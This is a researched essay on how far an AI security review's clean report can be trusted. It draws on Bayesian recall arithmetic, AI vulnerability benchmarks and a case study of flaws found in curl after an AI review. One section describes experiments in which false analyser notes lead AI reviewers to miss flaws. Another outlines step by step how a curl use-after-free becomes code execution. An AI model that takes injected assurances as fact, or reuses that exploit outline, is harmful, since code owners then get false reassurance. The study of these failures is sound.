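The Poisson distribution is a common model for counts of things that occur independently at some average rate, such as typing errors in a book. Suppose the number of serious flaws in the service follows a Poisson distribution with a known mean m, and the review finds each flaw independently with probability r (recall, now meaning the share of flaws found). Then the number found and the number missed are independent Poisson counts, with means mr and m(1 − r). If m is 2 and recall is 0.7, the review misses 0.6 flaws on average, and the chance that it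 misses at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. Because the two counts are independent, that chance is the same whether the review finds no flaws or finds five and the owner fixes them all.

Rallis and Lansdowne (2001), in *Reliability estimation for a software system with sequential independent reviews*, calculated the chance that all faults have been found, both before and after seeing how many the reviews found, and showed when the two results agree. Vasanthi and Arulmozhi (2013), in *Software reliability estimation using Bayesian approach*, extended the analysis to several types of fault. They call it "a remarkable result" that, with a Poisson prior, confidence that no fault remains depends on the number of reviews, their detection probabilities and the prior mean, but not on what the reviews found.

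How much a clean report should change the owner's beliefs about the remaining flaws depends on whether the owner already knows the average number of flaws in programs of this kind. Here the owner doesn't know whether the service is the kind of program that averages half a flaw or the kind that averages six, and a clean report is evidence for the lower average. In this model, the number of flaws found is evidence about the number that remain only because it is evidence about the average.

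A gamma distribution can describe the owner's uncertainty about the mean. With shape 1 and rate 0.5, low means are the most likely, but there is a 14% chance that the mean is above four. The expected number of flaws is still 2. The chance that the service has at least one flaw before the review is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 67%.

If the review finds k flaws, the owner's distribution for the mean becomes a gamma with shape 1 + k and rate 0.5 + r. Once the owner has fixed those flaws, the chance that none remain is [(0.5 + r)/1.5]^(k + 1). With recall r at 0.7, the fraction is 0.8, so a clean report leaves a 20% chance of at least one flaw. If the review finds five flaws and the owner fixes them, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%.

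| Recall | Chance of a remaining flaw after a clean report | After one flaw found and fixed | After five found and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47% | 72% | 98% |
| 50% | 33% | 56% | 91% |
| 70% | 20% | 36% | 74% |
| 90% | 7% | 13% | 34% |

These figures assume that the review raises no false alarms and that the repairs introduce no new flaws. Even so, at a recall of 70%, an owner who fixes four flaws still has a 67% chance of having at least one more, the same chance of having any flaw as before the review. The repairs still helped, because the average number of flaws fell from 2 to 1.25, but finding four flaws also showed that the code was worse than the owner had thought.

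With p at 67%, r at 0.7 and no false alarms, the earlier formula gives 37.5% rather than 20%. The 20% is lower because a service with several flaws gives the review several chances to find one. A reviewer that finds 70% of individual flaws gives a clean report to only 12.5% of the flawed services in this example, so r in the earlier formula should be 0.875. Anyone who uses that formula has to know whether a published detection rate is the share of individual flaws found or the share of flawed services in which the review found at least one.

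The owner's report includes neither. "I reviewed the code and found no serious vulnerabilities" is compatible with every row of the table, so the chance of a remaining flaw could be 7%, 47%, or still the original 67% if the model barely looked. The owner can't calculate that chance without a figure for recall.

A detection rate measured in a different setting doesn't help much either. Watson and colleagues cite a study in which the covid test detected 93% of infections from fluid washed out of the lungs, but 32% from throat swabs. If we put those rates into the GP's calculation and change nothing else, his chance of having covid after a negative result is 40% with the lung fluid and 87% with the throat swab. Similarly, a model's recall may be high for memory errors in C programs and low for missing permission checks in an invoicing service.

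### Misses that come together

The calculations that involve several flaws all assume that the review finds or misses each flaw independently. That is doubtful, because a model that misunderstands who counts as staff, for example, will probably miss every flaw that depends on that distinction.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much this can matter. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should have sent out a sound signal underwater. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, mostly along the planned flight path, and heard nothing.

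Stone, Keller and colleagues later drew up a probability map of the seabed for the French accident investigators, which they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They account for a failed search in the same way as the owner: they multiply the probability of each place by the chance that the search would have missed the wreck there, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. They estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The chance of hearing at least one was 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they survived or failed together. They used a weighted average of 77%, giving more weight to the second case.

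The new search found the wreck in April 2011, after a week, in an area that the ships had already covered. Investigators recovered one beacon and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it produced no signal. Both beacons had apparently failed. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons, so they had also drawn a second map assuming that neither worked, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of it. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) adds that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as already cleared.

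Stone and colleagues made a similar allowance for the first six days of flights over the ocean, when nobody spotted any debris. Such a complete failure was hard to believe on their assumptions, so they gave a 70% probability that the flights had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

The owner can make the same allowance. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the review didn't work at all, perhaps because the harness never loaded the right folder, and that its recall is otherwise 70%. With the same gamma prior, a clean report raises the chance that the review didn't work from 25% to 44%, because a review that doesn't work always comes back clean. Five reported flaws would have shown that the review was working. After a clean report, the chance of a remaining flaw is 41%, compared with 32% if the review's recall were always 52.5%, which is the same average.

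How much a second clean report should change the reader's belief depends on how independent the two reviews are. For the owner who starts at 60%, with r at 0.7 and c at 0.9, two clean reports from independent reviews bring the chance of a flaw down to 14%. If the second review misses exactly what the first missed and raises exactly the same false alarms, the chance stays at 33%. Two runs of one model probably fall in between, since chance affects what each run finds but both runs have the same blind spots.

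Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. *A sequential Bayesian generalization of the Jelinski–Moranda software reliability model* gives each fault its own rate at which testing exposes it. Testers quickly find and remove the faults with high rates, so the ones that remain tend to be harder to find. A reviewer who finds 70% of the flaws in fresh code may therefore find a much smaller share in code that others have already reviewed.

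### One flaw is enough for an attacker

A review with high recall can still be unlikely to find every flaw, because recall is an average over flaws. Josh Aas guessed that well-resourced projects might remove 95% of their existing vulnerabilities. If a program has 20 vulnerabilities and each has an independent 95% chance of being removed, one remains on average, and the chance that at least one remains is 64%.

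Bertolino and Strigini offer a second standard for accepting software, under which a program passes if it probably fails less often than an agreed limit, even if it still contains faults. That may be good enough for ordinary customers, but an attacker who knows about a rare fault will trigger it on purpose.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a large product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, an attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but the stated hours actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The correction strengthens Anderson's point, because Paddy almost certainly still gets in even though Brian does 10,000 times as much testing.

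The invoicing service has 40,000 lines, far fewer than the 35 million lines of Windows 2000, on which Anderson modelled his example. One of his three ways out of the trap is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find its bugs. A good review might find every serious flaw in a service this small. If the review's recall is that high, its clean report could mean a lot.

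Some practitioners reject the idea that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must be perfect. *The worst truism in information security* argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it is worth, which they can achieve with flaws still in the system. They can isolate parts of it so that an attacker needs several flaws in a row, hash passwords so that stolen ones are less useful, and monitor for intruders, who must then avoid every mistake themselves. These measures don't change the probability that a flaw remains, but they make a remaining flaw less dangerous to the owner. A 20% chance of a remaining flaw is easier to accept if a break-in would expose one customer's bills than if it would expose everyone's.

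The invoicing owner has nobody to watch for intruders, though, and can't assume that finding a remaining flaw would be expensive. An attacker who gets the code can run the same model on it. Because findings vary from scan to scan, the attacker can keep scanning until one turns up a flaw the owner's scan missed.

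## How often do AI reviewers miss flaws known to be present?

The owner needs a figure for recall to do the calculation, but nobody can measure recall on the invoicing service itself. Researchers measure it on other code in which they know of some flaws. They give a model the code without the list of known flaws and count how many of those flaws it reports.

The simplest tests use single functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Researchers take the versions of a function from before and after a security repair and ask the model about each separately. A good reviewer flags the flawed version and clears the repaired one. A model that called every function flawed would find all the flaws, and only its verdicts on the repaired versions would show that it can't tell the two apart.

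Harder tests give the model a whole program as it stood before anyone reported its flaws, so the model has to work out where to look. Many of these flaws are in the CVE catalogue, the public list of confirmed vulnerabilities. Other testers write programs and plant flaws in them. They know exactly which flaws they planted, but not which ones they introduced by accident.

### One function at a time

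In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on 150 functions in C, Java and Python. By their count, 78 had a known flaw and 72 had none. The models had to label each function "vulnerable" or "benign" and name the kind of flaw. The researchers work for SuperIntel, which builds specialised security models, and they also tested one of the company's models.

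The last column below shows (1 − r)/c, the formula from the owner's calculation. A "benign" verdict multiplies the odds that the function is flawed by this number, so a smaller number is more reassuring.

| Model | Flawed functions found | Sound functions wrongly flagged | Effect of a "benign" verdict on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | × 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | × 0.14 |
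| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | × 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | × 0.19 |
| SuperIntel's model | 85% | 10% | × 0.17 |
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | × 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | × 0.38 |

Dahiya and colleagues call the false alarms a crisis and argue that they make general models impractical for sorting real reports. For someone holding a clean verdict, though, they matter much less. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged nearly half of the sound functions, and its "benign" is still worth more than that of Codex 5.3, which raised about a third as many false alarms but missed more flaws. (The test counts a flaw as found only if the model names the right kind, so some of the misses may be functions that the model flagged for the wrong reason.)

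These figures don't apply directly to a review of a whole service. Suppose the invoicing program has 2,000 functions, nearly all of them free of flaws. Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 860 of them, and even Codex 5.3 would flag about 300. Such a review would never produce a clean report, and nobody could use it. A practical reviewer has to discard most of its potential findings, and it will discard some real flaws with them.

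### Whole programs

Much of the testing on whole programs concerns smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test built on 120 serious flaws in 40 bodies of contract code. Most of the flaws come from contests between human auditors to find them. An AI agent reads the code and writes a report, and a language model checks how many of the auditors' findings the report includes. The best of 14 combinations of model and harness found 45.6% of the flaws.

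*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test a few weeks later with 26 combinations, and the best one found 47.5% of the flaws. With that recall and the gamma prior from the earlier example, a clean report would lower the chance of a serious flaw from 67% to 35%.

Low recall may make clean reports on flawed programs seem more common than they are. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) notes that agents sometimes stop after finding one issue instead of going through all the code. If a program has three flaws and the agent stops after finding the first, its recall is 33%, but the owner still gets a warning.

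Peng and colleagues also ran a test in which each program counts for exactly one flaw, so stopping early can't lower the score. They collected 22 thefts from live contracts, all of which happened after the release of the models they tested. The best of eight combinations missed 35% of the flaws, and the worst missed 70%.

Five agents then tried, without hints, to repeat each theft on a copy of the blockchain, and all 110 attempts failed. Some harnesses discard any finding they can't demonstrate. If these agents had been required to show a profitable attack for each flaw they reported, all 22 contracts would have received clean reports.

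Scores on EVMbench have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, found 16.7% of the flaws, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, found 35 to 37.5%. Companies that sell specialised reviewers report higher scores. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports 67% for its own system and 47% for Claude Opus. Mahasenan (2026), in *AI Audit Benchmark Shows Major Gap in Smart Contract Security*, reports that the firm Cecuro claims 87.7% for its system, although the same article gives the count as 101 of 120 flaws, which is 84%. OpenAI published the test's tasks in February and both firms graded their own systems in April, so they had time to tune them to the test.

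Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, in which the model must achieve a concrete goal such as breaking into a system. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. The test can't measure recall because it has no list of known flaws, but its results suggest that current models would score at least as high as those tested in early 2026.

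AI models do worse on browser engines and the Linux kernel. In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed to trigger 143 of 344 flaws, a success rate of 58%, and the freely downloadable model GLM-5 triggered only 13. CyberMaterial, a security news site, later reported 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security version of the model. In an ordinary review, a model doesn't get the hints about files and types of flaw that these models had, but it also doesn't have to produce an input that triggers each flaw it finds.

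The closest match to the invoicing service is a set of five web applications that Dahiya and colleagues built with 118 known flaws, including an online shop, a project tracker and a bank. Here the agent gets no source code and has to attack the running site. Anthropic's Claude Code found 17 of the 118 flaws when the researchers simply asked it to test the site. With a browser and a professional attack tool it found 36. (The paper's abstract gives lower percentages, which don't match these counts.)

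With written testing procedures for each kind of flaw, it found 83 of the flaws, or 70%. For flaws like the one with invoice 1043, the procedure has the agent log in as two customers, request one customer's records from the other's account, and compare the responses. Without the procedure, the agents tried addresses haphazardly and lost track of which customer they were logged in as. The same procedures helped Gemini 3.1 Pro less. It found 48 flaws and reported 45 that weren't real, and in longer runs it began probing at random. The same team wrote the applications, the flaws and the procedures, so the procedures may fit these flaws better than flaws written by someone else.

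### An upper limit on recall from a real program

The October 2026 harness study by Galea Curmi and Wilde adds evidence from a real production program whose flaws were not public. They ran each of 24 model and harness combinations on it twice and, after review, counted 265 distinct security flaws that at least one run had found.

The program may contain more than 265 flaws, so dividing a model's count by 265 gives its maximum possible recall. The best performer on this count, GLM-5.3, averaged 121 flaws a run, or 46%. GPT-5.5 averaged 86.5, or 33%, and the weakest model averaged 11.5, or 4%. The models did better on serious flaws. The reviewers classed 91 of the 265 as high or critical, and GPT-5.6 Luna found an average of 60.5 of those a run, or 66%. The true figures are lower if there are flaws that all 48 runs missed. None of those runs found 65 of the 841 defects on the final confirmed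 list, though that list includes ordinary bugs.

Some flaws were missed because the models re-examined their own reports and wrongly rejected about one real finding in ten. They also correctly rejected 541 false reports, but 5.5 to 34.5% of the remaining security reports, depending on the model, were wrong or impossible to confirm.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran a small test with known flaws, using 21 C and C++ files from past vulnerabilities. They pointed each of four models at the right file without describing the flaw. Composer-2.5, a cheap model from the programming company Cursor, found 17 of the 21 flaws. GPT-5.5 found 14, GLM-5.1 found 8, and the small model Gemma-4-31B found 4. GPT-5.5 missed a third of the flaws even when pointed at the right file, so spending more time opening files wouldn't have helped.

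### The same model with another prompt

A model's findings vary from run to run, so it has no single fixed recall. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice. Of the flaws a model found in at least one run, the most consistent model found 83% in both runs, and the least consistent found 35% in both.

The wording of the prompt can affect how many flaws a model finds more than chance does. A short prompt contained little more than a request to review source code for security vulnerabilities. A long one included instructions to think like an attacker, guidance on rating severity, a list of about 27 kinds of flaw and ways of getting around login checks. GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 flaws per run with the short prompt and 71.5 with the long one, but its share of false reports also rose, from 13% to 28%. GPT-5.5's average rose only from 80 to 86.5, which could be chance.

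The long list describes the invoice flaw almost word for word, as record numbers that the program looks up without checking who owns the record. An owner's question, "Is it safe to launch?", is much closer to the short prompt. Using a short prompt may make little difference with a strong model, which fits the GitHub team's worry about overprompting, but it could more than halve what a review with a weaker model finds.

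Similarly, when the researchers added a map of which functions call which to the long prompt, only Gemma, the smallest of the four models, found more security flaws. Changing the harness also matters, but less. Peng and colleagues found that an open-source harness beat the model makers' own in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points.

### Conventional analysers

Companies used static analysers long before language models. These tools read source code without running it and raise an alert wherever the code matches a hand-written rule. They are fast and cheap, and many firms run one on every change. A requester might reasonably hope that a clean result from an analyser would make up for a doubtful one from an AI.

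In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared the alerts of two common analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, with the results of separate security tests on working Python programs written by three AI models. On a benchmark called SecEvalPlus, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on which model wrote them. The analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the failing programs.

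Another benchmark, BaxBench, runs real attacks against working web applications. At least one attack succeeded against 41% of the 166 working applications from the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The analysers flagged 32% of these vulnerable applications and, as the published percentages imply, about 36% of those that withstood the attacks. By the owner's formula, a clean result here is worthless, because the chance that an application is insecure is 41% before the analysis and about 42% after a clean result.

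A third benchmark, RiskyPy, includes only tasks whose sample solutions set off an alert, and the analysers caught 80 to 94% of its insecure programs. The tools' scores range from 4% to 94% depending on how the flaws were chosen, and any of the AI models' scores could vary in the same way.

The analysers do badly on SecEvalPlus because many of its flaws have no recognisable pattern. A rule can detect a dangerous command, but it doesn't reliably detect that a program failed to compare two company names when it should have. The flaw with invoice 1043 is of this kind.

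A clean result means even less when an AI has been rewriting the code in response to the alerts. Lunghi and colleagues tested such rewriting in 12 comparisons on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, but an independent judgment of security confirmed a significant gain in only two.

### When a tool says the check is there

Many harnesses combine the two methods by giving the model an analyser's output as evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what a model does when that evidence is wrong. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of flawed and repaired C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of past vulnerabilities. They used eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

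Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser so that they would know which of its notes were true. For each risky operation in a function, such as reading an entry from a table by its number, the analyser lists which checks the program has made by that point and what the function fails to guarantee. Liu and Gao then had the models audit the same function with different notes. Some flawed functions came with a false assurance that the missing check was there, and some repaired functions came with a false alarm that the newly added check was missing. A model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function.

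The comparison used true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes changed. True notes on their own barely helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

False assurances made several models miss more flaws. deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The detection rate fell by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 13 and 14 points for two other models. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared more of the repaired functions, 79% compared with 67% with true notes.

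The models' written answers suggest why. When a model is told that a check is missing, it usually goes to the line in question, finds the check and dismisses the alarm. When it is told that the check is present, it tends to repeat this as fact and move on to something else. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false claims that a check was missing and 28% of the false claims that one was present.

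When Liu and Gao asked the model only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could have exposed most of the false assurances if it had checked them. Part of the difference may remain, though, because to refute an alarm the model has to find one line that provides the protection, while to refute an assurance it has to establish that no line does. Among 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, it refuted every false claim for 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the flawed ones.

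An earlier pilot with 30 pairs supports this. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes, but only five or six when Liu and Gao turned the notes into a checklist, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list.

The researchers first saw the pattern in four configurations. Before running the other seven, they wrote down their predictions and analysis plan, and the new results confirmed the predictions. On average, false assurances moved those seven models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". But neither had much effect on Kimi K2.6, which calls nearly everything vulnerable. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed unaffected on the first set of functions but lost 11 points on another.

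Telling the model not to trust the notes didn't work reliably. The best wording presented each assurance as a claim still to verify. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions Liu and Gao had used to choose it. On new functions, the gain shrank from 18 points to about 8 and was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who tunes a review prompt on a handful of known flaws could similarly overestimate how well it works on new code.

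Checking the claims in a separate step did work. One call to the model compares every claim in the notes with the code and quotes the line that settles it. A second call does the audit, with the refuted claims marked as contradicted by the code. In a test on 300 fresh pairs, with the method fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls.

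The study covers only short, isolated C and C++ functions, mostly with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and none of the models come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Liu and Gao made up the false notes, while a real analyser makes different mistakes, which may be harder to expose. The size of the effect is also unsettled, since deepseek-chat lost 8 points to false assurances, rather than 11, when all its test sets were pooled.

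Even so, the result somewhat supports Anthropic's warning that a wrong statement in the owner's notes can hide a vulnerability. If the owner writes that the program checks every customer's permissions, the model may not check whether it does. Other researchers have found that text around the code can influence a reviewer's verdict.

### Flaws that no benchmark contains

A model may do well on a past flaw because its training data described the flaw. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 EVMbench code bases date from before August 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, notes that the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 runs to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025. The audit reports that serve as the answer key were probably in the training data, and blocking internet access during the test doesn't change that.

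The 22 thefts were an attempt to avoid this problem, but they leave the effect of memory unclear. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from second place on EVMbench to last on the thefts, as we would expect if it had been remembering answers. But the best score was higher on the thefts than on EVMbench. The two sets differ in too many other ways to separate memory from skill. For example, each theft involves a single flaw that someone had already exploited. No model can have memorised the flaws in the owner's new service, so a recall figure inflated by memory would overstate the share of them that a model would find.

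EVMbench's answer key, a list of flaws found by human auditors, is also incomplete. When an agent reports something that isn't on the list, OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether it is a false alarm or a flaw the auditors missed. The score therefore measures agreement with the list and leaves out false alarms. Paired functions have a milder form of this problem, because a "repaired" function may still contain a different flaw.

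A benchmark of past flaws can't include flaws that nobody has found, such as the one in Google's Markup tool before 2023. The flaws that remain tend to be harder to find, so recall on known flaws probably overstates how many of them an AI reviewer would catch, especially in old code that many people have searched. A new invoicing service probably has more ordinary mistakes, and the benchmarks are a better guide to how many of those a reviewer would catch. Six of the 22 thefts used flaws that all or nearly all of the agents detected, and Peng and colleagues list missing access checks among the familiar flaws that an AI scan can catch.

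## What was later found in software that an AI review had largely cleared?

Benchmarks can only measure misses among flaws listed beforehand. Another way to measure misses is to take a real program in which an AI review found almost nothing and see what other people later find in it. The best-documented case is curl, the program and library for transferring data. The curl project publishes the first and last affected version for every vulnerability it confirms, so anyone can check whether a flaw was already there when an earlier reviewer read the code.

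### The report of 6 May

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, never ran Anthropic's Mythos model. His promised access was delayed for weeks, so somebody who already had access ran it on curl and sent him the result on 6 May 2026, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The model divided the files among several subagents, which read them in parallel, and rechecked each suspected flaw against the source code. It also looked for variants of the flaws on curl's list of past vulnerabilities, and used no conventional analyser.

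The report said it covered all three versions of HTTP, FTP at "full depth", all minor protocols, all login methods, connection reuse, certificate checks in every supported encryption library, the command-line tool, and more. It described curl as one of the most fuzzed and audited C programs in existence. (Fuzzing means testing a program with random or mangled input.) It therefore considered finds "unlikely" in the "hot paths", which it listed as HTTP/1, TLS encryption and the core of URL parsing. Further down, it stated "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found."

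The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent some hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs without classifying them as vulnerabilities.

So this wasn't quite a clean report, but it would have been one for someone who asked only about serious flaws. It was also much better than the one sentence the invoicing owner received, because it gave a scope, a method and reasons.

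Stenberg had expected a long list. He explained the short one by noting that three other AI tools, from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had already gone through curl in the previous eight to ten months. Their findings had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". But he also wrote that the bugs on the list were "absolutely not the last bugs to find or report", and new reports arrived while he was drafting the post.

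### The next five months

Curl's next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026) calls that the highest number for any curl release up to then, and attributes it to a surge in searching prompted by Stenberg's post. AISLE sells an AI code reviewer, so it has an interest in the story. In July the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports so that they could rest. Stenberg expected people to save their finds for August.

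The September release fixed nine more vulnerabilities. On 7 October, Stenberg announced 22 for the following week, one of them of high severity (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). By release day there were 24 (Stenberg, *curl 8.23.0*, 2026), and two days later the team had confirmed another five (Stenberg's newsletter, 16 October 2026). By November the total for 2026, including the months before the Mythos report, had reached 81 (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*).

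The maintainers didn't expect this many vulnerabilities either. In late May, a few weeks after the report, they estimated that curl might publish 55 in 2026. By mid-September, at least 65 were published or pending, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 18 September 2026.

A later find counts as a miss only if the flaw was in the code that Mythos read. Stenberg doesn't identify the exact version, but curl 8.20.0 came out on 29 April, a week before the report, and is a close stand-in. By mid-November, curl's vulnerability table listed 46 flaws in that version. curl's *CVEs* page, which gives the first affected version of each flaw, shows that the 46 include all the flaws from June and September, and the other 19 are from October.

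| Release | Vulnerabilities published | Already in version 8.20.0 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 18 | 18 |
| September | 9 | 9 |
| October | 24 | 19 |
| Total | 51 | 46 |

The June release introduced the other five, and Mythos may never have reviewed that code. One of the 46 is almost certainly the flaw that Mythos found, since curl's advisory credits a finder "powered by Mythos". That leaves 45 flaws that the review either missed or didn't recognise as vulnerabilities.

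### Where the missed flaws were

Curl's published lists and advisories name 35 of those 45. At least 21 of the 35 were in areas that the report listed as covered:

| Area listed as covered | Later flaws | An example |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 | 5 | curl sends private data before it has checked the server's certificate |
| Login methods | 4 | curl frees the same memory twice during a login |
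| Reuse of connections | 4 | curl ignores a change of client certificate |
| Certificate checks | 3 | a server gets around a check for one particular key |
| FTP and minor protocols | 3 | a server turns a download into an upload |
| Command-line tool | 2 | curl skips the check on an SSH server's identity |

Most of the other 14 involve cookies, leaked passwords, WebSocket connections or functions that other programs call. Some of them arguably belong under HTTP or "all file parsers", so 21 is a cautious count.

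Curl keeps a connection open after a transfer so that the next transfer to the same server can reuse it. This is safe only if both transfers have the same security settings. The one flaw that the team confirmed from the Mythos report was that curl could reuse a connection whose encryption settings didn't match. Other people then found four more flaws of the same kind, including one that had been there since version 7.7, released in 2001, so Mythos had found only one of at least five.

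The search for variants also missed some flaws that closely resembled a known one. On 29 April, curl published a flaw in Digest, a login method. A program that logged in to one proxy (a server that passes traffic on) and then switched to a second would send the second proxy the login data meant for the first. In June, curl published two more flaws, which the maintainers rated medium severity. One was the same leak when the computer's environment settings chose the proxies, and the other was the same leak between two websites. If Mythos was working from an up-to-date list of curl's past vulnerabilities, it missed two near-copies of a week-old entry. Whenever curl announces new flaws, Stenberg writes, an "army of AI-using researchers" gives them to their models and looks for similar mistakes.

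The line about memory safety proved the least accurate. Curl is written in C, a language in which the programmer must reserve memory, release ("free") it when it is no longer needed, and not use it afterwards. At least eight of the flaws in version 8.20.0 are memory errors. In six of them curl uses memory that it has already freed, in one it frees the same memory twice, and in one it reads past the end of a buffer. Curl's advisories show that some were old, including a use of freed memory in the code for FTP downloads that dates from version 7.21.0.

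The report had explained its zero by arguing that curl's defences "systematically" close off the kinds of bug that a program of this size would normally have. Curl limits buffer growth, the size of numbers it accepts from outside and the length of server replies, and it guards against overflow when it copies data. These defences do protect against data that is too big for the space reserved for it, but they do little to stop a program from using memory it has already given back, which is what seven of the eight flaws involve. An experienced C programmer could have noticed this gap on 6 May without finding any of the flaws, but the invoicing owner couldn't have.

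"Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" was still an accurate account of the search, but readers who took it to mean that curl had none were wrong.

Stenberg himself came close to that reading when he wrote in May that the model "correctly found no problems" in the hot paths. Nobody could have known then that this was correct. In September curl published several flaws in its TLS code, including one that let a server bypass key pinning and one in which curl used freed memory while working with OpenSSL. It is debatable whether these flaws were in the hot paths. Pinning, for example, is an optional check in which the user names the only key that curl should accept.

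### The high-severity flaw

The most serious of the later finds, CVE-2026-92392, counts as a miss only if it was in the code when Mythos read curl. According to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), it affects every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. Version 8.12.0 came out ten releases before 8.20.0, so the flaw was already there. It is a memory error in the HTTP/2 code, which the report listed as covered.

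*A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains how an attack works. For each transfer, a program that uses curl's library creates a "handle", a block of memory that holds everything about that transfer. Suppose the program starts uploading a file to a server that an attacker controls.

1. The server tells curl to pause the upload, sends part of a reply, and cancels the transfer while leaving the connection open.
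2. Curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a stray pointer to the handle, meaning a note of where it was in memory.
3. The program sees that the transfer has failed and frees the handle. That memory is now available for other uses.
4. When the program shuts down the rest of curl's machinery, curl finds the stray pointer and behaves as if the transfer were still going. It sends the server a request that reveals where things are in the computer's memory, and reserves space for the answer. With the right sequence of events, that space is where the handle used to be.
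5. The server's answer overwrites the old handle, including the address of a function that curl is about to call. Curl then runs the attacker's code.

An attacker needs a lot of luck for this to work. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and the attacker's code has to fit into about 23 bytes. Memory also has to be laid out in a particular way, which varies with the version of Linux, the encryption library and the program that uses curl. Stenberg thinks a real attempt would most likely just cause a crash. For these reasons the team rated the flaw high rather than critical. Even so, before this one curl had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021.

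Some programs make the first two conditions easy to meet. Suppose the invoicing service uses curl to send each bill to a web address that the customer supplies, such as that of their accounting system. Any customer can then supply the address of their own server, and 135 kilobytes is an ordinary size for a PDF. The AI that reviewed the owner's 40,000 lines had no reason to report this, because the flaw was in a library the service uses rather than in the service's own code.

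Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find the flaw and reported it on 15 September. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Anthropic's model had missed the flaw in its review four months earlier. Stenberg doesn't say which model the scanner used, so it could have succeeded because of a better model, a longer search or a different method. The May review had its subagents read separate files in parallel, which seems poorly suited to a flaw that appears only when a cancelled upload, a freed handle and a later shutdown occur in the right order.

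### How much this counts against the report

Mythos found one of at least 46 flaws in curl, so its recall, the share of flaws it found, was at most about 2%. At least six of the flaws were rated medium or high, and it found none of those. The best model in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test found up to 46% of the security flaws in a production program. If Mythos had had an independent 46% chance of finding each flaw in curl, the probability of it finding at most one would have been below one in a billion. Recall measured on one program can evidently be a very poor estimate of recall on another.

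However, the 2% is weak evidence that Mythos is a poor reviewer, because by May years of fuzzing, several paid audits and three AI tools had already removed the flaws that were easy to find. Stenberg said at the time that the first tools had many more and easier bugs to find, and that new ones were slowly becoming harder to find. The same model would probably have found a larger share on fresh code.

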